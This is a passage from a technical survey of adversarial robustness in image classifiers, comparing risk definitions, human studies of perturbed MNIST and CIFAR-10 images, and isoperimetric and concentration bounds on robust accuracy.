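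The estimated radius can still be too large. In a small dataset, the nearest example with a different label may be far away even though an uncollected image with a different true label lies much closer. The adaptive loss also shares a limitation with Suggala and colleagues' definition. Each ball stops where the true label changes, so the test doesn't check whether the classifier's prediction changes too.

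### Low error-region risk is hard to learn

Gourdeau and colleagues choose error-region risk because they want an attack to succeed only by making the classifier disagree with the truth. They point out that when the balls around the data overlap enough to form one connected region, label-based risk can be zero only if the true labelling is constant. As the radius grows, label-based risk eventually requires the classifier to give the same answer everywhere. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* makes the same choice because its learning problems have many inputs near the boundary between classes, where ν is high.

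The true labelling always has an error-region risk of zero, but a learner may be unable to find it. Suppose the first two bits of every string in the data are equal. The true label could be a copy of the first bit or the second, and a learner cannot tell which from any number of examples. Both rules have a standard risk of zero. But if an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. The classifier's error-region risk is therefore at least 1/2 under at least one of the two rules.

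Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to almost every set of possible rules. Suppose the data can have any distribution, the attacker can flip a single bit, and the number of examples the learner needs can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of bits and of the required precision. The learner can then guarantee low error-region risk only for trivial sets, which contain either one rule or two rules that disagree on every input.

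Restricting the distribution helps. For rules like those in the FIND-S experiment and uniformly random strings of n bits, a learner can succeed if the number of bits an attacker can flip grows no faster than log n, but not if it grows faster. If the true rule is long, a random sample probably contains no string labelled 1, as in the experiment, so the learner can't tell the true rule from another long rule that uses entirely different bits. An attacker who can flip half as many bits as the rule contains can make the two rules disagree on almost half of all strings.

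These results concern what can be learned from random examples about inputs outside the data. Error-region risk depends on those inputs, so the results don't show that label-based risk is easier to reduce.

### The case for the simpler scores

The main argument against error-region risk is that it requires labels nobody has. Gourdeau and colleagues note that even a learner who could ask for the true label of any input might be unable to calculate error-region risk for real-valued inputs, because the ball contains infinitely many of them. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* describes local membership queries, a more limited kind of access that lets the learner ask only about points within a fixed distance of its training examples. People could label such points when they are images, but only for a tiny part of each ball.

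Suggala and colleagues propose using a network trained on a large amount of related data as an approximate reference. This would make the missing labels easy to obtain, but the reference could share the tested classifier's mistakes, and comparing the two would not reveal them.

A more modest approach is to run an ordinary attack and ask people to label the images it finds. If the classifier's prediction for an image differs from the human label, that image is a confirmed error. The share of original images with at least one confirmed error is a lower bound on error-region risk for the sample. This bound could be far below the true risk, because an attack that looks for changed predictions isn't designed to find images where the true label changes but the prediction doesn't.

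The bounds derived above are a better reason to keep the simpler scores. Pang and colleagues say their constant C can't be calculated precisely in practice, and neither can ν. But ν depends only on the images, the true labels and the radius, so one good upper estimate would work for every classifier tested on that dataset at that radius. If the estimate were 1%, label-based risk would be within one percentage point of error-region risk for all of them.

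An estimate of ν would also show which rankings by label-based risk must hold under error-region risk. Two classifiers must keep the same order if their label-based risks differ by more than 2ν. The top two CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench differ by 0.61 percentage points, so even if their reported figures are exact, this rule guarantees their order only if ν is below about 0.3% at a radius of 8/255.

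## Do small perturbations change what an image shows?

Researchers have tested the truth proximity assumption by measuring how far apart differently labelled images are and by asking people what perturbed images show. The assumption looks safe based on the distances, but people's answers show that it fails for at least a fifth of MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, a common choice for that dataset, and probably for a few percent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

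### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which covers some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image | Smallest distance between differently labelled training images | Attack radius |
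|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images, such as three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples. All the distances are more than twice the attack radius, so the balls around two differently labelled images never overlap.

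Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap makes perfect robust accuracy possible in principle. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A perturbed image x′ within r of x is at most r from x's class and at least 2r − r = r from every other class, so the prediction stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack radius. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness seen in practice comes from current training methods, not from the data.

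The theorem covers every image a class can contain, but the measurements were limited to images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect closer pairs to be too rare to matter on the test sets. But the theorem also assumes the original label is correct throughout the ball, so it can't be evidence that perturbations preserve the true label.

Distances between MNIST images can overstate how large a perturbation must be to change the digit a person sees. The pixels are nearly all black or white, so a 4 and a 9 that differ only in the stroke closing the top are almost 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. But adding that stroke to the 4 in grey, at a brightness of 0.4, moves the image by only 0.4, and a person may read the result as a 9. The distances between MNIST images don't reflect this because few of its digits have grey strokes.

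### Changing the digit but not the prediction

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an altered image whose true class has changed while the network's output has not. They built a reversible ImageNet network that turns a photograph into 1,000 class scores plus a remainder that plays no part in the prediction. They then combined one photograph's scores with another's remainder and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first.

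Those alterations had no size limit, so they don't test truth proximity within a ball. The same group added a limit in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) has the fullest results.

Tramèr and colleagues' attack alters MNIST test digits without using a classifier. For each digit, it rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other classes to find a close match. It then moves each pixel's value towards the match, by at most the radius. They altered 100 digits this way, and one author altered another 50 by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty evaluators each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at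 least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Alteration | Share of digits that changed for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | 88% |
| Automated, about 26 pixels changed by any amount | 55% |

The evaluators were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, so ordinary disagreement can't explain these results. If their consensus is the true label, each percentage is a lower bound on the truth-change rate for its sample, because a better alteration might have changed more digits. The results also confirm that distances between dataset images are a poor guide to how large a perturbation must be to change what an image shows. Every MNIST test image is at least 0.812 from any differently labelled training image, yet perturbations of 0.4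 changed most of the digits altered by hand.

### Why a stable mistake improves the score

The table covers cases where a classifier labels the original image correctly. It shows whether the classifier labels a perturbed copy correctly, and whether prediction-change risk counts that copy as a successful attack.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | right, not counted | wrong, counted |
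| **True label changes** | wrong, not counted | right if it matches the new label, but still counted |

Label-based risk gives the same result as prediction-change risk here, because the prediction on the original image matches its label. A classifier can therefore lower both risks by keeping its prediction the same even when a perturbation really changes the image's class.

In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the simple example of an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel with brightness below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. On a purely black-and-white digit, no perturbation that changes each pixel by less than 0.5 can affect its prediction. But this step also erases a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 that makes people read a 4 as a 9, so the classifier can't distinguish the two images.

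Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in published defences. The table compares each model's robust accuracy, measured using ordinary attacks and the original labels, with how often the model agreed with people about the automatically altered digits.

| Model | Robust accuracy, radius 0.3 | Agreement with people, radius 0.3 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.4 | Agreement with people, radius 0.4 |
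|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Trained on attacked images, radius 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which uses black-and-white images | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ABS, the version without that step | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |

The undefended network has the worst robust accuracy and agrees with people most often. The agreement figures at radius 0.3 come from only about 21 digits, so one digit changes them by about five points. The relation between robust accuracy and agreement isn't exact, since ABS has little robust accuracy at these radii but agrees with people less than the undefended network does.

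A more controlled comparison used networks with the same architecture, trained on images attacked at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed less often with people about the changed digits. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more, and its robust accuracy at 0.3 was only 6%. Training had made it too insensitive to real changes without protecting it much at that radius.

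### A certified model that people disagree with

The sharpest result is a proof that, for 87% of test images, Zhang and colleagues' (2019) MNIST model predicts the original label under every perturbation up to 0.4. Its label-based risk and prediction-change risk are therefore both at most 13%.

On the 100 digits with automated alterations of 0.4, the model's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, they matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. People saw a new digit in 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that never changed a correct prediction would match people's labels at almost exactly the same rates.

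The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels. If the correct label is taken to be what people saw, the model's error-region risk on the handmade sample is at least 88%. By the earlier lower bound, another model with equally stable predictions would still have an error-region risk of at least 75% if the truth-change rate is at least 88% and the model's prediction-change risk is at most 13%.

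Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST contains patterns that predict the label but have little to do with what makes a digit that digit. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8 and is hardly affected by perturbations of 0.4. A person drawing an 8 could easily use fewer bright pixels, but MNIST's digits are so uniform that a classifier relying on such clues still does well on the test set. Randomly rotating and shifting the training images made networks agree with people more often, though networks trained at large radii still agreed with them less often than an undefended network did.

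A perturbation of 0.4 is very large, and Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models resisted perturbations that large. They also cite evidence from photographs, most of it at radii well above those in benchmarks. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of 25/255, three times the usual radius. Co and colleagues (2018) made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, another ImageNet class, with a perturbation of 16/255, four times the usual radius.

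### What people see in attacked CIFAR-10 images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how people classify images perturbed within the benchmark radius of 8/255. They used their own model, which leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at this radius. Three members of the research team classified the attacked version of each of these images and then the original, and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

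The three people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average. They did clearly better on the originals but still got more than a tenth of them wrong. If the people and GPT-4 had also got the other 7,371 images right, the people's average accuracy would have been 90.46% and GPT-4's would have been 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters recognized the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. One image of a horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed any class clearly.

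Both risks count the model's changed prediction on the dog-like horse as a failure, although it is arguably right, since most of the people agreed with the model about what the image showed. This is the reverse of the problem on MNIST, where stable predictions were credited even though they were wrong.

The truth-change rate puts an upper limit on meaningful robust accuracy, because even a perfect classifier's predictions change when the true class changes. The study suggests several values for this limit, depending on which images count as changed.

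| What counts as a changed image | Images out of 10,000 | Highest meaningful robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most people and the model see the same wrong class | about 284 | about 97.2% |
| Too few raters recognize the original class | 727 | 92.7% |
| Any error, averaged over the three people | 954 | 90.5% |

The 97.2% figure best fits the definition of the truth-change rate because it requires a different class, not just an unclear picture. The 90.5% figure is probably too low for these images because it includes mistakes people would have made without any attack. But all three figures could be too high as upper bounds. AutoAttack was used to fool one model, not to change what people see, and nobody checked the balls around the other 7,371 images for class changes. On MNIST, manual alterations at 0.4 succeeded more than twice as often as automated ones.

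Bartoldson and colleagues also used hundreds of training runs to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and ideal training data. They take the match with the human figure as support for this limit. The match is suggestive, but the forecast extrapolates far beyond the 74% that their best model reached, and the human figure comes from only three people, all on the research team.

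If even the smallest count is right and 284 images really changed class, the truth-change rate on the test set is at least 2.8%. The top two CIFAR-10 models are guaranteed to keep their order under error-region risk only if that rate is below about 0.3%, so their ranking could be different if attacked images had their own labels.

Removing the invalid images raises the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This makes the score fairer to that model, but researchers can't simply drop the same 727 images when testing other models, because an attack on another model would produce different perturbations and would probably make different images invalid.

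### A shifted guess and a changed label

A perturbation can influence a person's answer without changing the image's true class. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. The viewers had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet radius, and were designed to fool ten networks at once.

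In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. To test whether the perturbations simply made pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also flipped the same perturbations upside down before adding them. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse with the normal version than with the flipped one. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the attacker's class more often than chance.

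Elsayed and colleagues argue that they fooled people without changing the true class, because viewers with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. Truth proximity therefore seems to hold for these images even at 32/255. One exception is a cat picture, not used in the experiment, that already looked rather like a dog. After the attack it looked even more like one, however long one studied it.

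The network an attack targets seems to matter as much as the radius. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), who found that images designed against networks trained to resist attack fool people more easily. Giving people extra time doesn't always help with these images. A plausible reason is that a pattern that means nothing to people can fool an ordinary network, while a robust network changes its answer only if the picture starts to look like something else. If so, truth proximity becomes less reliable as classifiers improve, because a larger share of the attacks that still work also change the image's true class.

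Some studies test only whether people notice a perturbation. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted 25 attacked and 25 clean images into "perturbed" and "clean". They identified 27.4% of the attacked images when the perturbation size was 8 (out of 255) and 42% when it was 16. These low rates don't establish truth proximity, because if an attack changed a horse into an ordinary-looking dog, someone who never saw the original might suspect nothing. A second test compared attacks with the same limit of 16. People flagged 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% from two others, so the limit alone doesn't determine how visible a perturbation is.

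In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked beyond small perturbations by using an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' answers, with ten people judging each picture.

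Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The average had to be 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagree, a person's choice matches exactly one of them. But a classifier that labeled the pictures as people do could have scored far above the others, and none did. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous.

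Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that weren't used to create the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people noticeably more often. The pictures could lie far from any photograph, so the study doesn't measure the truth-change rate at 4/255. It does suggest that keeping predictions stable near photographs does little to make a classifier's class boundaries match the ones people see.

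### Measuring direction as well as size

Perturbations with the same norm can have very different effects on what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. They also added random noise of the same size to the original photograph, and the noise was imperceptible. So no ℓ2 ball around the original can include all such harmless noise without also including the pineapple image.

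*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* proposes a measure of a perturbation's threat called Projected Displacement. A perturbation is safe if it preserves the image's true class and unsafe if it changes that class. For each image, the method treats the directions towards training examples with other labels as unsafe. A perturbation's threat value depends on its size and how closely it aligns with any of these directions.

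Suppose an image has two pixels, both 0.2, and the only training example from another class is (0.8, 0.2). Adding 0.3 to the first pixel moves the image straight towards that example, while adding 0.3 to the second moves it at right angles to that direction. The two perturbations are the same size in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm, but only the first has a high threat value.

In experiments on ImageNet, heavy noise, blur and compression had low threat values, while changes that altered the class did not. One example applies four perturbations to a photograph of rose hips, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation leave the rose hips recognizable and have lower threat values than the fourth perturbation, which changes the class. The threat measure separated safe from unsafe perturbations about as well as DreamSim, a neural network fine-tuned on people's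 judgments of similarity, without needing a trained network of its own. Existing attacks need little modification to use it, and the paper adapts AutoAttack to test models from RobustBench.

Prediction-change risk could limit perturbations by their threat value instead of using the ball. If the limit excluded every perturbation that changes the image's true class, any changed prediction on a correctly classified image would be a real mistake. The risk would still not count wrong predictions that stay the same under every allowed perturbation.

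In practice, the limit can't guarantee that a perturbation leaves the class unchanged. The unsafe directions come from training examples, so the measure can underestimate a perturbation that changes the class in a way no training example suggests. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a classifier could store one labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example.

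## What theorems about changed predictions prove

Researchers have proved lower bounds on prediction-change risk for whole families of classifiers, and even for every classifier. The bounds for every classifier have the drawback that they also apply to the true labelling, which is itself a classifier.

### A limit for linear classifiers

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) studied classifiers with two labels, using the prediction-change version of robustness measured in the ℓ2 norm. For linear classifiers that make few errors, they proved an upper limit on robustness that depends on the distance between the average images of the two classes. They also showed that random noise has to be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation to flip a linear classifier's prediction, by a factor that grows with the square root of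 the number of pixels.

Their main example uses tiny images that each contain one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The vertical images are also slightly brighter. A person would look at the line's direction. No linear classifier can separate the classes by direction, but one can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels. In a 2 × 2 version, each pixel is 0.05 brighter than it would otherwise be in vertical images and 0.05 darker in horizontal ones. Subtracting 0.05 from all four pixels of a vertical image brings it to this classifier's decision boundary. That perturbation has an ℓ2 size of only 0.1, and no other linear classifier with perfect accuracy is more robust. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction, and flipping its prediction requires a change that visibly alters the line.

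If the line's direction defines the true label, this theorem about changed predictions also proves that the classifier makes mistakes, because the line is still vertical after the perturbation. This is possible because the true rule isn't linear, so the limit on linear classifiers doesn't apply to it.

### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* removes the restriction on the classifier and instead assumes that the images come from a generator g, which turns a list z of d random numbers into an image g(z). The numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Many image generators of the time worked this way.

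The generator must also be smooth, so that similar lists produce similar images. In the simplest version, moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, where L is a fixed number called the Lipschitz constant. The robustness r(x) is the distance from an image x to the nearest image the generator can produce that gets a different prediction. Allowing perturbed images the generator can't produce could only make this distance smaller, so a lower bound on the share of images with r(x) ≤ η is also a lower bound on prediction-change risk at radius η.

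Let pᵢ be the share of images to which the classifier gives label i, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The theorem gives

Pr[r(x) ≤ η] ≥ sum over labels i of [Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ)], where Φ(aᵢ) = 1 − pᵢ.

The classifier affects the bound only through how often it gives each label. Its design, training and accuracy make no difference.

### Why most images are close to a changed prediction

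The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The classic isoperimetric problem is to enclose a given area with the shortest possible boundary. The Gaussian version is to choose a set of lists with a given probability so that the other lists near it have as little total probability as possible. The best choice is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. So if a set has probability Φ(a), the lists in it or within distance t of it have probability at least Φ(a + t).

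| Distance t | Set that starts at 50% | Set that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | at least 84.1% | at least 9.2% |
| 2 | at least 97.7% | at least 37.2% |
| 3 | at least 99.9% | at least 75.0% |
| 4 | almost 100% | at least 95.3% |

These figures are the same for every d, but the typical length of z is about √d. If d is 10,000, z typically has length about 100, yet it is within distance 2 of any given set of probability 1/2 at least 97.7% of the time.

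For each label i, the inequality applies to the set of lists whose images get some other label. This set has probability 1 − pᵢ, and the lists within distance t of it have probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t). Subtracting the set itself leaves lists with label i that are at most t from a list with a different label. Moving from one to the other changes the image by at most Lt, so setting t = η/L gives the term for label i in the theorem's sum.

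### A perturbation of twice the Lipschitz constant

Suppose η = 2L and the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images. A simplified form of the theorem then puts the share of images whose prediction can change at

1 − √(π/2) · e⁻² ≈ 0.83

or more. The full formula gives 95.4% for two equally common labels and 99.5% for ten. For a constant classifier it gives 0, as it should. But a classifier that gives the same label to 99% of images and another label to the rest doesn't escape, because at least 37% of its predictions can change.

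Whether 2L is a small perturbation depends on the generator. If the images are scaled to the same typical length as z, and L is 1, then 2L is about 20% of an image's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000. The theorem is therefore most worrying for generators that are smooth and high-dimensional.

The bound can't be improved in general, because a classifier whose boundary is flat in the space of lists can match it exactly. Classifiers with many scattered regions put far more lists close to a changed prediction. With d = 100 and two labels arranged like a checkerboard, at least 99.4% of lists are within 0.05 of a changed prediction, compared with 4.0% for a flat boundary through the centre.

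### The limit for CIFAR-10

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* also compares the limit with real networks. For CIFAR-10, it uses a generator with d = 100 and estimates the generator's smoothness numerically. The table gives the distance within which the prediction changes for a quarter of the images. Each distance is a fraction of the typical length of an image, or of a list in the first row.

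| Distance to a changed prediction | Theoretical limit | VGG | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between lists | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
| Between images the generator can produce | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| To any image | 0.10 | 0.00023 | 0.00020 | 0.0020 |

If any perturbed image is allowed, the limit is 500 times the distance measured for the standard Wide ResNet and 50 times the distance for the adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why these networks are so easy to attack. The result for SVHN is similar, with a limit of 0.36 and a best measured distance of 0.014.

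The limit may be too high, since the estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative. When distances are measured between lists, where smoothness doesn't matter, the limit is only about four to six times the measured distances. But much of the gap for the standard Wide ResNet arises because the network is especially weak on images unlike those it normally receives. The smallest change that alters its prediction is about 30 times smaller when any image is allowed than when the result must be an image the generator can produce.

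The paper proves that a classifier can avoid most of this extra weakness by classifying the nearest image the generator can produce instead of the input itself. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance s. Since x is itself a generated image, the nearest one is at most s from the attacked image, and so at most 2s from x. The attack can succeed only if 2s is at least the distance from x to the nearest generated image with a different prediction. For the standard Wide ResNet, this method would raise the distance in the last row from 0.0002 to at least about 0.003. However, finding the nearest generated image is hard in practice.

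A related theorem applies to real images if the generator's distribution is close to theirs, even if the two don't match exactly. It limits the average distance from a real image to a changed prediction, with an allowance for the mismatch.

### The same theorem changes the true labels

The proof doesn't depend on where the labels come from, so it also holds with the true labelling c in place of the classifier h. If no true class contains more than half of the images, perturbations of size 2L can change the true label of at least 83% of them (the truth-change rate ν). The earlier lower bound on error-region risk is prediction-change risk minus ν, so it can't exceed 17% even if every prediction can change.

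Another theorem in the paper concerns two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of images. If no label is too common, then for at least 83% − 2δ of images, a single perturbation of size 2L changes both classifiers' predictions. The paper offers this to explain why the same adversarial example often fools different networks. But one of the two classifiers could be the true labelling, in which case δ is the other's standard risk. With ten equally common classes and a standard risk of 5%, at least 73% of images would have a perturbation that changes both the prediction and the true label. The theorem doesn't determine whether the new prediction matches the new label.

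*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* draws the same conclusion about human vision. Either small perturbations can fool people on any classification task, or natural images don't come from a smooth, high-dimensional generator. The human tests described earlier support the second possibility at the radii used in benchmarks, because people's errors on attacked CIFAR-10 images were far below 83% of the test set.

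According to the paper, generators with d = 100 pose no contradiction because their limits are still large. For more complex images, it suggests generators that use a separate function for each class. There then need not be a smooth path from a cat to a dog, so the argument that the true labels must change no longer applies.

### Expanding the error region instead

Diochnos and colleagues object that changing a prediction doesn't guarantee a misclassification. They instead apply an isoperimetric inequality to the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Every input close to this set has a perturbed version that is misclassified, whether or not the perturbation also changes the true label. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the proof for smooth generators can be adapted in the same way.

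This argument applies only if the classifier already makes some mistakes, because a perfect classifier has no error region to expand. Theorems about changed predictions instead require the classifier to use more than one label.

Diochnos and colleagues prove their result for uniformly random strings of n bits, where the attacker flips bits. It applies to any true rule and any classifier, not just the monotone conjunctions used to compare the definitions. For large n, the number of flips that is always enough to raise error-region risk from μ to μ′ is about

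√n · [Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)] / 2,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Raising the risk from 1% to 50% takes less than 1.17√n flips, or 117 bits when n is 10,000. Twice as many flips raise it to 99%.

Suppose a classifier of 10,000-bit strings is wrong only on those with at most 4,884 ones, just over 1% of all strings. About half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, and an attacker can move any of these into the error region by changing at most 116 ones to zeros. This is the worst case for the attacker, because any other error region of the same size can be reached from at least as many strings with at most 116 bit changes.

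Under the formula, reducing the standard risk a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, increases the number of flips needed to reach 50% by only 60%, to about 186.

Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the result to any concentrated space, meaning one where most points are close to every set that contains at least half of the probability. Let α(b) be the largest share of points that can be farther than b from such a set. They prove that if the standard risk exceeds α(b), the error-region risk at radius b exceeds 1/2.

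The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the points were farther than b from the error region. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b) of points would be within b of this set. The error region's share is larger than α(b), so it would contain one of those nearby points. Some point in the set would then be within b of the error region, which contradicts the assumption.

Random bit strings, points on a high-dimensional sphere, and points drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional cube are all concentrated. As the dimension of these spaces grows, a smaller perturbation, relative to the typical distance between points, is enough to make a classifier with a fixed error rate fail almost everywhere. Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a version for changed predictions, which requires that no label account for nearly all predictions. They leave open whether images are concentrated.

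### Error regions within each class

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the error-region argument to generators with a separate function for each class. The classes can then be far apart, so the theorem can guarantee mistakes without guaranteeing that true labels change. If the classifier is wrong on at least 5% of each class and the perturbation is as large as L, its robust accuracy, measured here by error-region risk, is at most about 75%.

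The limit on robust accuracy is weaker if errors don't occur in every class. If there are ten equally common classes and the only errors are in one of them, half of which is misclassified, the same calculation limits robust accuracy only to about 92%. In experiments with generated versions of MNIST and ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained to resist attack fell far short of the limits their theory implied.

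### How concentrated are real images?

Generators are only models of image data, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure concentration from the images themselves in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a set that contains a given share of images but grows as little as possible when expanded. If such a set exists, concentration alone can't force a classifier whose error rate equals that share to be vulnerable on a larger share of images than the expanded set contains.

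For the ℓ∞ norm, their method groups the most densely packed images into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. For the ℓ2 norm, it builds the error region from balls. The method chooses each error region using training images and measures the region's growth on test images. The table compares these regions with trained classifiers. The first two classifiers are networks by Madry and colleagues (2018), and the third is the leading ℓ2 model on RobustBench, tested at a radius of 0.5.

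| Data and radius | Share of images in the set | Share after expansion | Classifier's standard risk | Classifier's risk under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.49 | 5.14% | 5.83% | 4.46% | 15.03% |

The gap is small on MNIST but large on CIFAR-10. The classifiers' risks are label-based, while the expanded sets give error-region risk. These two kinds of risk can differ by at most ν, and ν would have to be above 20% to explain the difference in the second row.

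The search could also have missed sets that grow even less. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found some by searching over half-spaces instead of boxes. This raised the estimated limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%, for classifiers with a standard risk of around 5%. An error region containing about 5% of the images can therefore grow to contain less than 7%. They conclude that concentration isn't the main cause of classifiers' weakness on the datasets they tested. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, also describes a wider gap between theory and practice after the improved estimates.

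The set of all images whose average brightness is above some level is a half-space, and it shows why photographs can behave so differently from random bits. A perturbation of 8/255 can change the average by at most about 0.03, so it can move only images just below the cut-off into the set. Few photographs are that close to the cut-off, because photographs vary widely in brightness. In random strings of 10,000 bits, by contrast, the share of ones has a standard deviation of only 0.005. Flipping 117 bits can change that share by 0.012, which is more than two standard deviations.

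### Where classifiers actually make mistakes

The brightness example is also unrealistic. A classifier that got every very bright image wrong and every other image right would be quite robust for its error rate, but no sensible training method would produce it. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that concentration estimates are too optimistic because they ignore labels. They prove that for two overlapping Gaussian classes, the error region that grows most slowly is a half-space far out on one side, where the inputs are easy to classify. A trained classifier is more likely to make mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

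They therefore allowed only error regions whose images are ambiguous to people. They measured label uncertainty with CIFAR-10H, which has many people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's uncertainty is one minus the share of people who choose the recorded label, plus the share who choose the most popular other label. If the recorded label is "cat" and 70% of people say "cat" while 30% say "dog", the uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. Average uncertainty was below 0.1 for the whole test set but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust models got wrong.

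Zhang and Evans then required the error region to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with a standard risk of at least 8%, this reduced the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%. The 82% limit is more realistic, but it applies only to classifiers whose error regions meet this uncertainty requirement, and a better search could raise it.

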